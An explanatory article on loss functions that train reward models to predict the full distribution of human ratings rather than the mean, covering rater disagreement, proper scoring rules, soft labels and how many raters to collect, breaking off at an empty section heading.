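# Loss functions that predict the whole distribution of human preferences instead of the mean

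## Human ratings, reward models and disagreement

A loss function measures how far a model's output is from its target during training. When the target is human opinion, the usual choice is mean regression, in which the model outputs one number per item and the loss is the squared difference between that number and people's ratings. This trains the model to predict the average rating. A distributional loss function instead trains it to predict what share of people would give the item each possible rating. Much of the interest in such losses comes from the training of language models, the systems behind chat assistants, because their developers rely heavily on human opinion and the people they ask often disagree.

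### How judgments train a language model

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and no developer can afford to have a person read every answer a model produces in training. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed how to address both problems in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a software agent's behaviour and picked the better clip in each pair. A separate network learned from these picks to score any clip, and the agent then trained to earn high scores from that network. People had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did.

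The network that learned to score is called the reward model, and it stands in for human judgment. The policy is the part that acts. In language model training, the policy is the language model itself, and the reward model scores its responses to prompts. Training pushes the language model towards responses that score highly, so anything the reward model has failed to learn about people's opinions is missing from the signal that shapes the policy.

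The human data come in two main forms, ratings and comparisons. To build *HelpSteer2*, a dataset of ratings, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) took prompts mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, generated two responses to each, and had at least three people score every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If the first three helpfulness scores were more than two points apart, two more people scored the response. Their reward model is a large language model with one extra layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into five numbers. They trained it with squared error, so this is mean regression.

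*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes MultiPref, a comparison dataset of about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four people. They marked which response was better, or a tie, and whether the winner was slightly or significantly better. Comparisons don't include absolute scores, so a reward model usually learns from them through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one response depends on the difference between the two responses' scores.

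Ratings and comparisons may not capture the same preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a finding by Bansal and colleagues that preferences inferred from ratings significantly disagree with those inferred from rankings, for both human and AI annotators. Some developers also replace human raters with a language model, called an LLM judge. Mean regression, majority votes and LLM judges all tend to leave out how opinions on a single response are distributed.

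### The preference distribution

A preference distribution is the share of a population that would give each possible rating, or make each possible choice, for the same item. Suppose 100 people rate one long, heavily formatted answer for helpfulness from 0 to 4 (the numbers are invented):

```
0  █████  25%
1  ███    15%
2  ██     10%
3  █████  25%
4  █████  25%
```

The mean rating is 2.1, but fewer people chose 2 than any other rating. A reward model that outputs 2.1 predicts the mean exactly, and the same output would also be correct for an answer that nearly everyone found middling.

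In practice nobody sees the whole population. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, work with the observed distribution instead, which is a set of simple proportions:

$$\hat{p}_k(x) = \frac{n_k(x)}{n(x)},$$

where $n(x)$ is the number of people who rated item $x$, and $n_k(x)$ is the number of them who gave it rating $k$. Lyu and colleagues add that a count over a few people can differ from the distribution in the population. With three raters it can hardly do otherwise, because every share has to be 0, a third, two thirds or 1.

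### Why judgments of one response differ

Zhang and colleagues sorted cases of disagreement in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref by cause, and conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than annotator error. The most common cause was verbosity, where one rater wants a long answer and another a short one. It appeared in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Format, the expected level of expertise and taste also came up often. Some prompts were ambiguous. For "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response introduced itself as a database and the other displayed a command prompt, and both are reasonable attempts. Outright errors in a response played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases (a case can have several causes). The conclusion rests on the researchers' own reading of a modest number of examples. As a check, three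 of them labelled the causes of 50 new cases per dataset, and they agreed with each other only moderately.

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the term "variation" rather than "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold.

People are also inconsistent in their own ratings. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first rated it "much better" and 58.6% when they had rated it "slightly better". Some of the other cases may be changes to "about the same" rather than reversals. Still, a slight preference seems to only weakly predict what the same person will choose a few days later.

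In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. On some trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as their selection. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. Missing a swap is different from changing one's mind, especially since the page no longer showed the two responses side by side. Still, the result suggests that people often retain little of the choices they make.

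Annotators can be more self-consistent on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated on a five-point scale how similar two responses were, and when they saw a pair again after a substantial delay, no rating moved by more than one point. Different annotators agreed with each other much less, with a rank correlation of 0.467 for overall similarity. Judging similarity is different from stating a preference, so this does not contradict the 68% figure, but it means that self-consistency depends a good deal on the question.

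For numerical ratings, the two causes add up. If $Y$ is the rating, $x$ the item and $r$ the rater,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x) = \mathrm{Var}_r\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x, r]\big) + \mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x, r)\big].$$

The first term is the variance between people's typical ratings, and the second is the average variance within a person. Suppose half the raters typically give a 1 and half a 3, and each rates one point higher a quarter of the time and one point lower another quarter of the time. Differences between people then contribute 1 to the variance, and inconsistency within each person adds 0.5.

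A reward model's lack of information also produces spread, but in its predictions rather than in the ratings. A model trained on few prompts about tax law may put equal probability on all five ratings even where human raters would nearly all agree. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, argue that this makes a flat prediction ambiguous, since it could mean either that every answer is plausible to somebody or that nobody should trust the prediction. They recommend using the predicted distribution for variation among people and measuring the model's likely error separately. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) takes roughly this approach. It treats variance across several copies of a value-estimating network as a sign of too little data, and the spread of several annotations of the same action as a sign of disagreement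 among annotators.

More data helps with some of these causes much more than others. Training on more items reduces the spread that comes from missing information, because the model has more to generalise from. Adding raters for the same item makes the histogram more accurate but not narrower. If a quarter of the population would give a 0, 1,000 raters will show that more clearly than three. Repeated answers from the same person can be used to estimate how inconsistent that person is, and their average is a better estimate of the person's view, but the next single answer will be as erratic as before.

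Statisticians distinguish aleatoric spread, which is inherent in the data, from epistemic spread, which comes from lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives an introduction to the distinction. Baan and colleagues put human variation on the aleatoric side, which authors usually describe as irreducible. However, *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that reducibility depends heavily on what counts as knowledge. If the model learns who the rater is, or that the rater dislikes long answers, some of the disagreement becomes predictable. Researchers use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's judgment and that the model does not receive. Collecting more ratings without that context does not reduce the spread.

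### How often raters disagree

Early work on language models had already found that labelers disagree. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement even between labelers who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), hired labelers picked the same summary as the researchers about 73% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% of those they had talked over. Discussion removed a fair part of the original disagreement, perhaps because it cleared up things that one of them had missed, or because colleagues gave way to each other.

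Published datasets can make raters look more unanimous than they were. For HelpSteer2, Wang, Dong and colleagues clarified the guidelines, kept only the three annotations that agreed best for each response, and removed the roughly 10% of samples where helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. They discarded about half of all annotations in total. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They filtered the data because noisy labels can confuse a reward model, and they acknowledged that some of the differences could be individual preference. But the filter also removes the items most useful for studying disagreement. Zhang and colleagues later released the individual annotations behind both HelpSteer2 and MultiPref.

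In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often those annotations disagreed. In HelpSteer2, 43.49% of items had helpfulness ratings at least two points apart, and 24.34% had both low and high ratings. In 28.20%, the ratings formed separate clusters with a gap between them. Raters disagreed almost as often about correctness, with ratings at least two points apart on 41.99% of items. Calling in extra raters cannot have inflated the 43.49%, because they joined only where the gap already exceeded two points.

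In 45.64% of MultiPref's overall comparisons, each response had at least one rater who preferred it. For helpfulness alone, the share was 42.77%. Raters were unanimous on harmlessness for 87.11% of the items. Zhang and colleagues give lower figures for diverging preferences, about 39% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, but they left out pairs on which people had only slight preferences. Their HelpSteer2 figure is for pairs of responses, so its closeness to the 24.34% above is a coincidence.

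Inconsistency within individual raters could account for a large part of the observed splits, so 45.64% should not be read as the share of pairs on which people want different things. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose all raters share one favourite in each pair, and each of them picks it with probability 0.8. Two picks by the same person would then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, the retest figure from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Four such people would split on 1 − 0.8⁴ − 0.2⁴, or 59%, of pairs, with no difference in taste among them. The calculation ignores ties and applies the behaviour of ten people to another task, so 59% is not a reliable estimate.

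The harmlessness result is weak evidence that inconsistency doesn't explain all of the disagreement. If people were clicking carelessly, they should disagree about harmlessness as well, though many pairs probably contain nothing harmful on either side, which would make agreement easy. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) found similar evidence in a different task, where people judged whether one sentence follows from another and could tick several labels if they were unsure. They ticked only one in 83% of responses, and much of the variation came from confident people who disagreed with each other. A direct test for preferences over AI responses would be to have many people rate the same items twice.

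### Two other meanings of "distributional"

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, "distributional" usually refers to the return, the total reward the agent collects from some point onwards. An agent playing a dice game can make the same move twice and finish with very different totals. Distributional reinforcement learning predicts the whole distribution of those totals instead of their average. Some of the mathematics carries over to human ratings, but the spread has a different source. In the dice game, totals vary because of chance in the game and in the agent's later moves, even when everyone agrees on what each outcome is worth.

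The word can also describe the policy's outputs. A developer may want a language model to give varied responses when many users send the same prompt, and *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* belongs to the research on how similar such responses are. Producing varied responses is a separate problem from predicting how people will judge them. Even if a reward model perfectly predicts how people split over a long answer, a policy trained on the average of that prediction may still give every user the same answer.

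## Deciding whether the mean is enough

Suppose ten people rate each of two responses on a scale from 1 to 5. All ten give response A a 3. Five give response B a 1, and the other five give it a 5. Both responses have a mean rating of 3, so mean regression has the same target for both. But the variance is 0 for A and 4 for B, the highest that a 1–5 scale allows. The mean is enough for some decisions, but for others the developer needs to know how much the ratings vary.

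### Why squared error gives the mean

Let $f$ be the number that the model outputs for item $x$, let $Y$ be the rating from a randomly chosen person, and let $\mu(x)$ be the mean rating of that item. Split the error into two parts, $f - Y = (f - \mu) + (\mu - Y)$, then square it and average over raters:

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-Y)^2 \mid x] = (f-\mu)^2 + 2(f-\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[\mu - Y \mid x] + \mathbb{E}[(\mu-Y)^2 \mid x].$$

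The middle term is zero because ratings are on average neither above nor below their own mean. That leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-Y)^2 \mid x] = (f-\mu(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x).$$

The first term is smallest when the prediction $f$ equals the mean. The second is the raters' variance, which doesn't depend on $f$. The loss is $(f-3)^2$ for A and $(f-3)^2 + 4$ for B, so both have slope $2(f-3)$ and are smallest at $f = 3$. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives the general rule that adding a term that depends only on the label never changes the best prediction.

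Training updates a network's weights by passing this slope backwards through the network, so when the slope at the output is zero, no weight changes. A model too small to get every mean right will make errors on some items, but even then its outputs affect the total loss only through the gaps between predictions and means.

The variance makes training updates noisier, because developers usually update the weights on a small batch of ratings at a time. At a prediction of 3, a single rating of 5 for B gives a slope of −4 and a single rating of 1 gives +4, while every rating of A gives zero. The updates for B cancel on average, and the model's output doesn't show the variance. The variance also raises the final loss. A model that predicts both means perfectly has an average squared error of 2 over the two items, and a developer can't tell from that number alone whether the model is wrong or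 the raters disagreed.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the same result in terms of hidden context, showing that regression with squared error returns the average over that context. Some reward models, like the HelpSteer2 model, predict several attributes at once. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) gives the loss for these models as a sum of squared errors, one for each attribute, so the derivation applies to each attribute separately.

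### A loss that responds to the split

Now let the model output a probability for each of the five ratings. Networks usually do this by producing five unrestricted numbers, called logits, and converting them to probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

where $z_k$ is the logit for rating $k$. If $q_k$ is the share of raters who chose $k$, the cross-entropy loss is $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$. Substituting the formula for $p_k$ and differentiating gives a simple slope for each logit, $p_k - q_k$, which is the predicted share minus the observed share.

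Suppose the model starts with a uniform prediction of 0.2 for every rating. The mean of that prediction is already 3, so squared error on the mean would change nothing. The cross-entropy slopes are different for the two responses:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope for A | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Slope for B | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its slope. One step of size 1 on B raises the probabilities of 1 and 5 to about 0.26 each and lowers the other three to about 0.16. The same step on A raises the probability of 3 to about 0.40. The predicted mean stays at 3 in both cases, but the two predicted distributions now differ.

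### Proper scoring rules

Cross-entropy is one of many losses that compare a predicted distribution with the ratings people actually gave. Some of the others sound reasonable but reward the wrong prediction, so it helps to have a test. Write $S(p, y)$ for the loss when the model predicts distribution $p$ and a person gives rating $y$. The loss is a proper scoring rule if, for every true distribution $q$ and every prediction $p$,

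$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim q}[S(q, Y)] \le \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim q}[S(p, Y)].$$

A scoring rule is proper if no prediction has a lower expected loss than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other prediction has a higher expected loss. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. Some papers, including *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005 technical report; 2007 journal article), define scores as rewards, so higher scores are better.

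The log score, $S(p, y) = -\log p_y$, is strictly proper, and cross-entropy is its average over raters. To prove it, subtract the expected loss of an arbitrary prediction $p$ from that of the true distribution $q$:

$$\sum_k q_k(-\log q_k) - \sum_k q_k(-\log p_k) = \sum_k q_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The sums only need to include ratings that somebody gives, where $q_k > 0$. For any positive $t$, $\log t \le t - 1$, with equality only at $t = 1$. Applying this with $t = p_k/q_k$ gives

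$$\sum_k q_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k} \le \sum_k q_k\left(\frac{p_k}{q_k} - 1\right) = \sum_k p_k - 1 \le 0.$$

So no prediction has a lower expected loss than the true distribution. A tie requires $p_k = q_k$ for every rating that somebody gives. Those shares already add up to 1, so every other rating must have zero probability and the two distributions are identical. (If $p_k$ is zero for a rating that somebody gives, the loss is infinite and the inequality still holds.) For response B, the uniform prediction has an expected loss of $\log 5 \approx 1.61$, and the true split has an expected loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The gap of 0.92 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from the truth.

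Waghmare and Ziegel also state that minimising the expected value of a strictly proper rule across many items recovers the whole distribution of ratings for each item, just as minimising squared error recovers each item's mean. Any loss that always recovers the whole distribution must be strictly proper. The result assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent those distributions. With limited data, different proper rules can produce different models.

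Squared error on the mean of a predicted distribution is a proper but not strictly proper scoring rule, as Gneiting and Raftery point out. The true split for response B, a uniform distribution and a confident prediction of 3 all have a mean of 3, so they all have an expected loss of 4. A developer who gives a model five output probabilities but trains only their mean will therefore get the right mean and an arbitrary spread.

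The developer would make the problem worse by drawing a rating at random from the predicted distribution and penalising its squared distance from a real person's rating. Although the model would then produce ratings much as people do, the expected penalty for B is 8 if it predicts the true split and 4 if it always predicts 3. The penalty includes the variance of the predicted distribution, which the model can reduce to zero by always predicting the same rating. Gneiting and Raftery show that this rule is improper.

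Another tempting rule, which scores the model by the probability it gave to the rating that occurred, encourages overconfidence. If six people give a 1 and four give a 5, predicting the true distribution scores 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 on average, while predicting a 1 with certainty scores 0.6. Gneiting and Raftery tested a version of this rule on 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast was a bell curve based on five runs of a weather model, and the curves were too narrow because the runs were too similar to each other. Multiplying the curves' width by a factor between 1.62 and 2.41 gave the best average score under each of four proper rules, but the best factor under the raw probability rule was 0.05, which shrinks the curve almost to a point.

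### The assumptions behind squared and absolute error

Mean regression also has an interpretation as a distributional method with one strong assumption. Suppose ratings follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on the model's output $f$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The log score is then

$$-\log p(y) = \frac{(y-f)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

If $\sigma$ is the same for every item, the second term is constant and the first is squared error times a constant, so the best $f$ is the same under both losses. Minimising the log score maximises likelihood, so minimising squared error is equivalent to fitting a bell curve of the same width to every item. The best shared variance for A and B is 2, which is too large for one and too small for the other.

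Mean regression doesn't need ratings to be Gaussian, because the first derivation made no such assumption. The assumption is needed only for squared error to describe the whole distribution. Letting the Gaussian's width vary by item helps, but it isn't enough for B. A bell curve with B's mean of 3 and variance of 4 peaks at 3, a rating that nobody gave.

Minimizing the average absolute error, $|f - Y|$, gives the median instead of the mean, because the slope of the average is the share of ratings below $f$ minus the share above it. For A the median is 3. For B every prediction between 1 and 5 has the same average loss of 2, so the loss doesn't determine which one the model learns. If one of B's raters changes from 5 to 1, the median drops to 1, while the mean only falls to 2.6.

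The difference matters when comparing models as well as when training them. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price over 100,000 days and compared a forecaster who always gave the true expected value with one who predicted 0.05 every day. The informed forecaster had the lower squared error, 5.07 to 7.61, but the constant forecast had the lower absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, because most days' values were far below the mean. A developer who trains reward models with squared error and then ranks them by absolute error could similarly favor a model that predicts the mean less accurately.

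### When the mean suffices

The mean is enough if the decision depends only on average approval. A developer who picks the response with the highest average rating can treat A and B as a tie, since knowing about the split wouldn't change the choice. At first sight, training a policy on average reward also seems to need only the mean. However, averaging assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, so moving one person from 1 to 2 counts as much as moving another from 4 to 5.

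A good reason to want an average is that it takes account of how much people care as well as how many there are. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose customers are mostly well off. Information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, mildly inconveniences most of them and helps a few enormously. If 80% lose one point of benefit and 20% gain ten (invented numbers), the average is a gain of 1.2, even though most users would vote to leave the information out. They add that weighing strength of preference can also be dangerous, since it gives extra weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

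With yes/no labels, the mean determines the whole distribution. If the labels are 1s and 0s and their mean is 0.7, then 70% of people approve of the response and 30% disapprove. Squared error on these labels is the Brier score, which is a strictly proper scoring rule. For thumbs-up/thumbs-down data, switching to a distributional loss therefore only changes how errors are weighted.

The mean can also be enough on a longer scale if the deviations from the mean follow the same distribution for every item. Every percentile is then the mean plus a constant, so ranking responses by their harshest critics' ratings gives the same order as ranking them by their means. The developer can estimate the common distribution by pooling the deviations from all items. For A and B, this method would predict 25% of ratings at 1, 50% at 3 and 25% at 5, which is wrong for both.

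Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which people disagree about only some of the options. Each option is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone values the option at $a$. From 0.8 upwards, half the people value it at $2a$ and the other half at zero. The average is $a$ throughout, so mean regression would return a straight line that doesn't show the split in opinion from 0.8 upwards.

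On a 1–5 scale, items can't all have the same wide spread if some have means near either end. The variance of an item with mean $\mu$ is at most $(\mu - 1)(5 - \mu)$, which is 4 at a mean of 3 but only 0.76 at a mean of 4.8. Away from the ends, the developer has to check the data for differences in spread, and a few ratings per item can mislead. Wang, He and colleagues found helpfulness ratings at least two points apart on 43.49% of HelpSteer2 items, but that figure alone doesn't show that some items are more contested than others. If every item had the same spread, with raters equally likely to score it one point below its mean, at its mean, or one point above, three ratings would be two points apart on 12/27, or 44%, of items by chance. To show that items differ in spread, the developer needs more ratings for at least some of them.

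Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose $r^2$, the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between responses' means. A low value means that people's disagreement is large compared with those differences. It doesn't show that the disagreement varies from one response to the next, so one can't decide from $r^2$ alone whether the mean is enough.

### When the mean fails

Suppose the ratings are for safety, 1 means clearly harmful, and a developer wants to withhold any response that more than 10% of people would rate 1. Response A passes, but B fails badly, at 50%. The mean is enough in some cases. If it is above 4.6, at most 10% of people gave a 1, because a larger share would bring the mean below 4.6 even if everyone else gave a 5. If it is below 1.9, more than 10% must have given a 1. Between 1.9 and 4.6, which is most of the scale, two responses with the same mean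 can fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show a similar reversal in a trained model. They compared two responses, a refusal and a compliant answer, to a prompt asking for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. Their distributional model gave the compliant answer a higher mean score but a much wider spread, so ranking by the mean favours the harmful answer, while ranking by a low percentile favours the refusal. This is a single pair, and the spread came from training on separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels, rather than from people disagreeing about the same question.

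If the developer fixes the 10% rule before training, they can replace each "clearly harmful" rating with a 1 and every other rating with a 0, then train on those labels with squared error. This is simpler than predicting a full distribution. The mean of the new labels is the share of people who object, which is 0 for A and 0.5 for B. The same method works for any decision based on the average of a known function of the rating, such as one that counts a rating of 1 as a loss of ten and any other rating as a gain of one. A full distribution is more useful when the threshold may change later, or when several decisions with different rules rely on the same reward model.

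Preferences are harder to summarize with one number when people are divided. Dorka notes that when some people find a response appropriate and others don't, a reward model may predict an average score because that limits its penalty across the groups. For B that score is 3, which none of the ten raters gave. A developer who sees only the 3 might try to make the response a little better for everyone, while one who sees the split might look for what divides the two groups and write a version for each.

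The mean also gives little help in deciding when to ask a person. A developer might send every response with a predicted variance above 1 to a human reviewer. This would select B but not A, which no rule based on the mean can do. Another ordinary rating of B would only be another 1 or 5, which wouldn't resolve the disagreement. It is more useful to ask someone who can, such as the user who wrote an ambiguous prompt or someone with the authority to decide which group's view should prevail.

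## Turning human labels into a target distribution

A distributional loss compares the model's prediction with a target distribution, which the developer has to build from a limited number of human labels. This involves choosing a population, finding raters who represent it, and deciding how many of them rate each item and how much detail to keep from each answer.

### Choosing a population and sampling from it

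A preference distribution always describes some population. For a medical assistant, this could be the patients who will use it, doctors, or all adults in the country, and these groups may split differently over the same answer. No loss function can determine which group should count, though the mix of raters in a dataset sometimes determines this by accident. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, fine-tune LLM judges to match human rating distributions. One of their datasets, SummEval, has ratings of news summaries from both experts and crowdworkers. Pooling all the ratings of a summary would weight the two groups by how many of each the dataset's creators happened to hire.

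Even when the population is clear, the raters may not match it. Suppose half of a product's users are novices and half are specialists, but 80% of the raters are novices. If 10% of novices and 60% of specialists object to an answer, the share of raters who object is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%, while the share of users is 35%. The developer can correct this by weighting each specialist's rating by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each novice's by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. This requires a record of each rater's group, and if there are very few specialists, the weights amplify those few people's individual preferences.

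Quality filters also change the sample. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) reports that spam filtering distorts label distributions. The HelpSteer2 team kept the three annotations that agreed best for each response. If a developer applied that rule to yes/no labels from five raters, every item would look unanimous, because at least three of any five must agree. If 20% of the population objected to each item, only 6% of items would have any objections left after filtering. Some filter is usually necessary because some raters are careless, but removing people who fail questions with an undisputed answer is safer than removing people who disagree with the others.

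### How many raters per item

If a share $p$ of the population dissents and the developer picks $n$ raters at random, the chance that none of them dissents is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.2$, the observed shares behave as follows:

| Raters per item | Chance of seeing no dissenter | Chance that dissenters are the majority | Standard error of the observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 10% | 23 points |
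| 5 | 33% | 6% | 18 points |
| 10 | 11% | 0.6% | 13 points |
| 100 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 4 points |

If a share $p$ of people dissent on an item, the estimate of $p$ from $n$ raters has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so halving the error takes four times as many raters. With three raters per item and a true dissent rate of 20%, about half of the items show no dissent and about one in ten shows a majority dissenting.

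ChaosNLI contains 100 labels for each of several thousand sentence pairs, which raters labeled for whether one sentence follows from the other. The pairs came from two older datasets with five labels each. Lyu and colleagues cite the ChaosNLI finding that the majority label changed for 25% of the pairs selected from one dataset and 32% of those from the other. If there were two options and 20% of people chose the less common one, it would win a majority among five raters only 6% of the time. Opinion on these pairs was therefore probably much closer to an even split, although the old and new raters may also have judged differently.

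The benefit of adding raters falls quickly. With $K$ categories and $n$ raters, the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed label shares and the true ones is about $(K-1)/(2n)$ when $n$ is reasonably large. For three categories this is $1/n$, or 0.05 with 20 raters and 0.001 with 1,000. *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017) describes an experiment on sentence pairs with about 1,000 labels each. The researchers added randomly chosen crowdworkers one at a time and compared the label shares at each step with those from the whole crowd. The average divergence approached zero well before they had used all the labels.

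Few raters also make a model's test scores harder to interpret, since the test histograms contain the same error.

### What averages and majority votes remove

Many datasets don't keep the individual ratings at all. Xu, T.y.s.s and Plank, in *Position*, note that preference datasets routinely collapse several annotations into a single label. If the stored label is an average, the spread shrinks by a known factor. The sum of $n$ independent ratings, each with variance $\sigma^2$, has variance $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, which gives

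$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{n\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Half of response B's ratings are 1 and half are 5, so their variance is 4. The average of three ratings is 1 or 5 an eighth of the time each, and 2.33 or 3.67 three eighths of the time each. The variance of these averages is only 1.33, and three quarters of them fall between 1 and 5, where there are no individual ratings. A distributional loss would teach the model to predict this distribution of averages. A developer who knows $n$ can multiply the variance by $n$, which is three here, to recover the original 4. The shape is harder to recover, because the distribution of averages approaches a bell curve as $n$ grows, whatever the individual ratings looked like.

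Majority votes also distort the target by understating dissent, and adding raters makes this worse. If 20% of raters dissent on each of many similar items, a model trained on the majority vote of three raters per item learns to give the dissenting label a probability of about 10%. With five raters per item it learns about 6%, and with 100 it learns practically zero.

Some datasets record only which of two responses won. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang and colleagues trained one of their models on about 273,000 such pairs. Part of their method needs numerical targets, so they assigned 0.5 to every preferred response and −0.5 to every rejected one. A response that nearly everyone prefers therefore gets the same target as one that barely won. Wang and colleagues cite an agreement rate of only about 63% among annotators on Anthropic-HH, another preference dataset, so a fixed gap probably overstates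 many preferences.

A developer can always compute an average, a majority vote or a histogram from individual ratings, but can't recover the individual ratings from these summaries. It therefore makes sense to store every rating, with an anonymous code for the rater and any group membership the developer may later need for weighting. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* comes with a repository of public datasets that kept the individual labels.

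### Individual labels and soft labels

With the individual ratings in hand, the developer can train on them one at a time, or combine each item's ratings into a soft label, which gives each category the share of raters who chose it. A hard label names a single category. The two routes look different in code but give the same loss. Let item $i$ have ratings $y_{i1}, \dots, y_{in_i}$, of which $n_{ik}$ are in category $k$, and let $p_k(x_i)$ be the model's probability for that category. The average cross-entropy over the individual ratings is

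$$\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} -\log p_{y_{ij}}(x_i) = -\sum_k \frac{n_{ik}}{n_i}\log p_k(x_i).$$

The step only groups ratings that fall in the same category. The right-hand side is the cross-entropy against the soft label, so the two losses and their gradients are equal for every prediction.

Some developers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the soft label instead of cross-entropy. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) note in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that the two differ only by the entropy of the soft label, $-\sum_k q_k \log q_k$, which is constant during training. For ordered scales, Lyu and colleagues use the ranked probability score, which compares cumulative probabilities. With this score too, scoring individual ratings and scoring the histogram differ only by a constant.

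The equivalence holds only if all items have equal weight. If the developer pools all ratings into one list, an item with five ratings counts five thirds as much as an item with three. In HelpSteer2, two extra raters joined only when the first three disagreed strongly, so pooling ratings collected that way would give contested responses too much influence. Lyu and colleagues restore equal weight by dividing each item's loss by its number of ratings.

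Cross-entropy also stays unbiased when an item has few raters. It is linear in the soft label, and the soft label equals the true distribution on average over repeated draws of raters. The expected loss is therefore the loss against the true distribution, even with a single rater. Sampling error adds noise to training but doesn't shift the best prediction. Some other losses, such as the Wasserstein distance, give biased results when raters are few.

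In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) compared 14 training methods on six datasets, using two pretrained language models of different sizes and six evaluation metrics. One method trained on individual labels by repeating each item once for each person's label. Another trained on soft labels with cross-entropy, and a third used majority votes. The more elaborate methods included weighting items by how often their annotators sided with the majority, and training directly on the evaluation metrics. Across metrics, individual labels and soft labels beat the other methods in most cases. They did similarly well, as the derivation above suggests. The main practical difference is that repeating items makes the training set larger and training much slower.

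*On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026) compared majority votes with methods that use the variation in human labels, and found that these methods improved fairness in some configurations.

Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on top of frozen networks and changed only whether the target was a soft label or a majority vote. Soft labels lowered the divergence from the human distribution by 32% on ambiguous photographs, 13% on ChaosNLI and 16% on ratings of politeness. They call 32% the average, but their results average about 20%. Accuracy at predicting the majority label rose from 51.75% to 55.30% on ChaosNLI and barely changed on the other two datasets. The benefit doesn't require a hundred raters per item, since the politeness data had only 6.7.

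New annotations can improve a model just by correcting wrong labels, which would make soft labels look better than they are. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates the effect of corrected labels from the effect of soft labels by comparing models trained on the original labels, new majority votes and new soft labels. On a set of ambiguous images, moving from the new majority votes to the soft labels added 4.0 to 7.1 points of accuracy.

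### Training with one label per item

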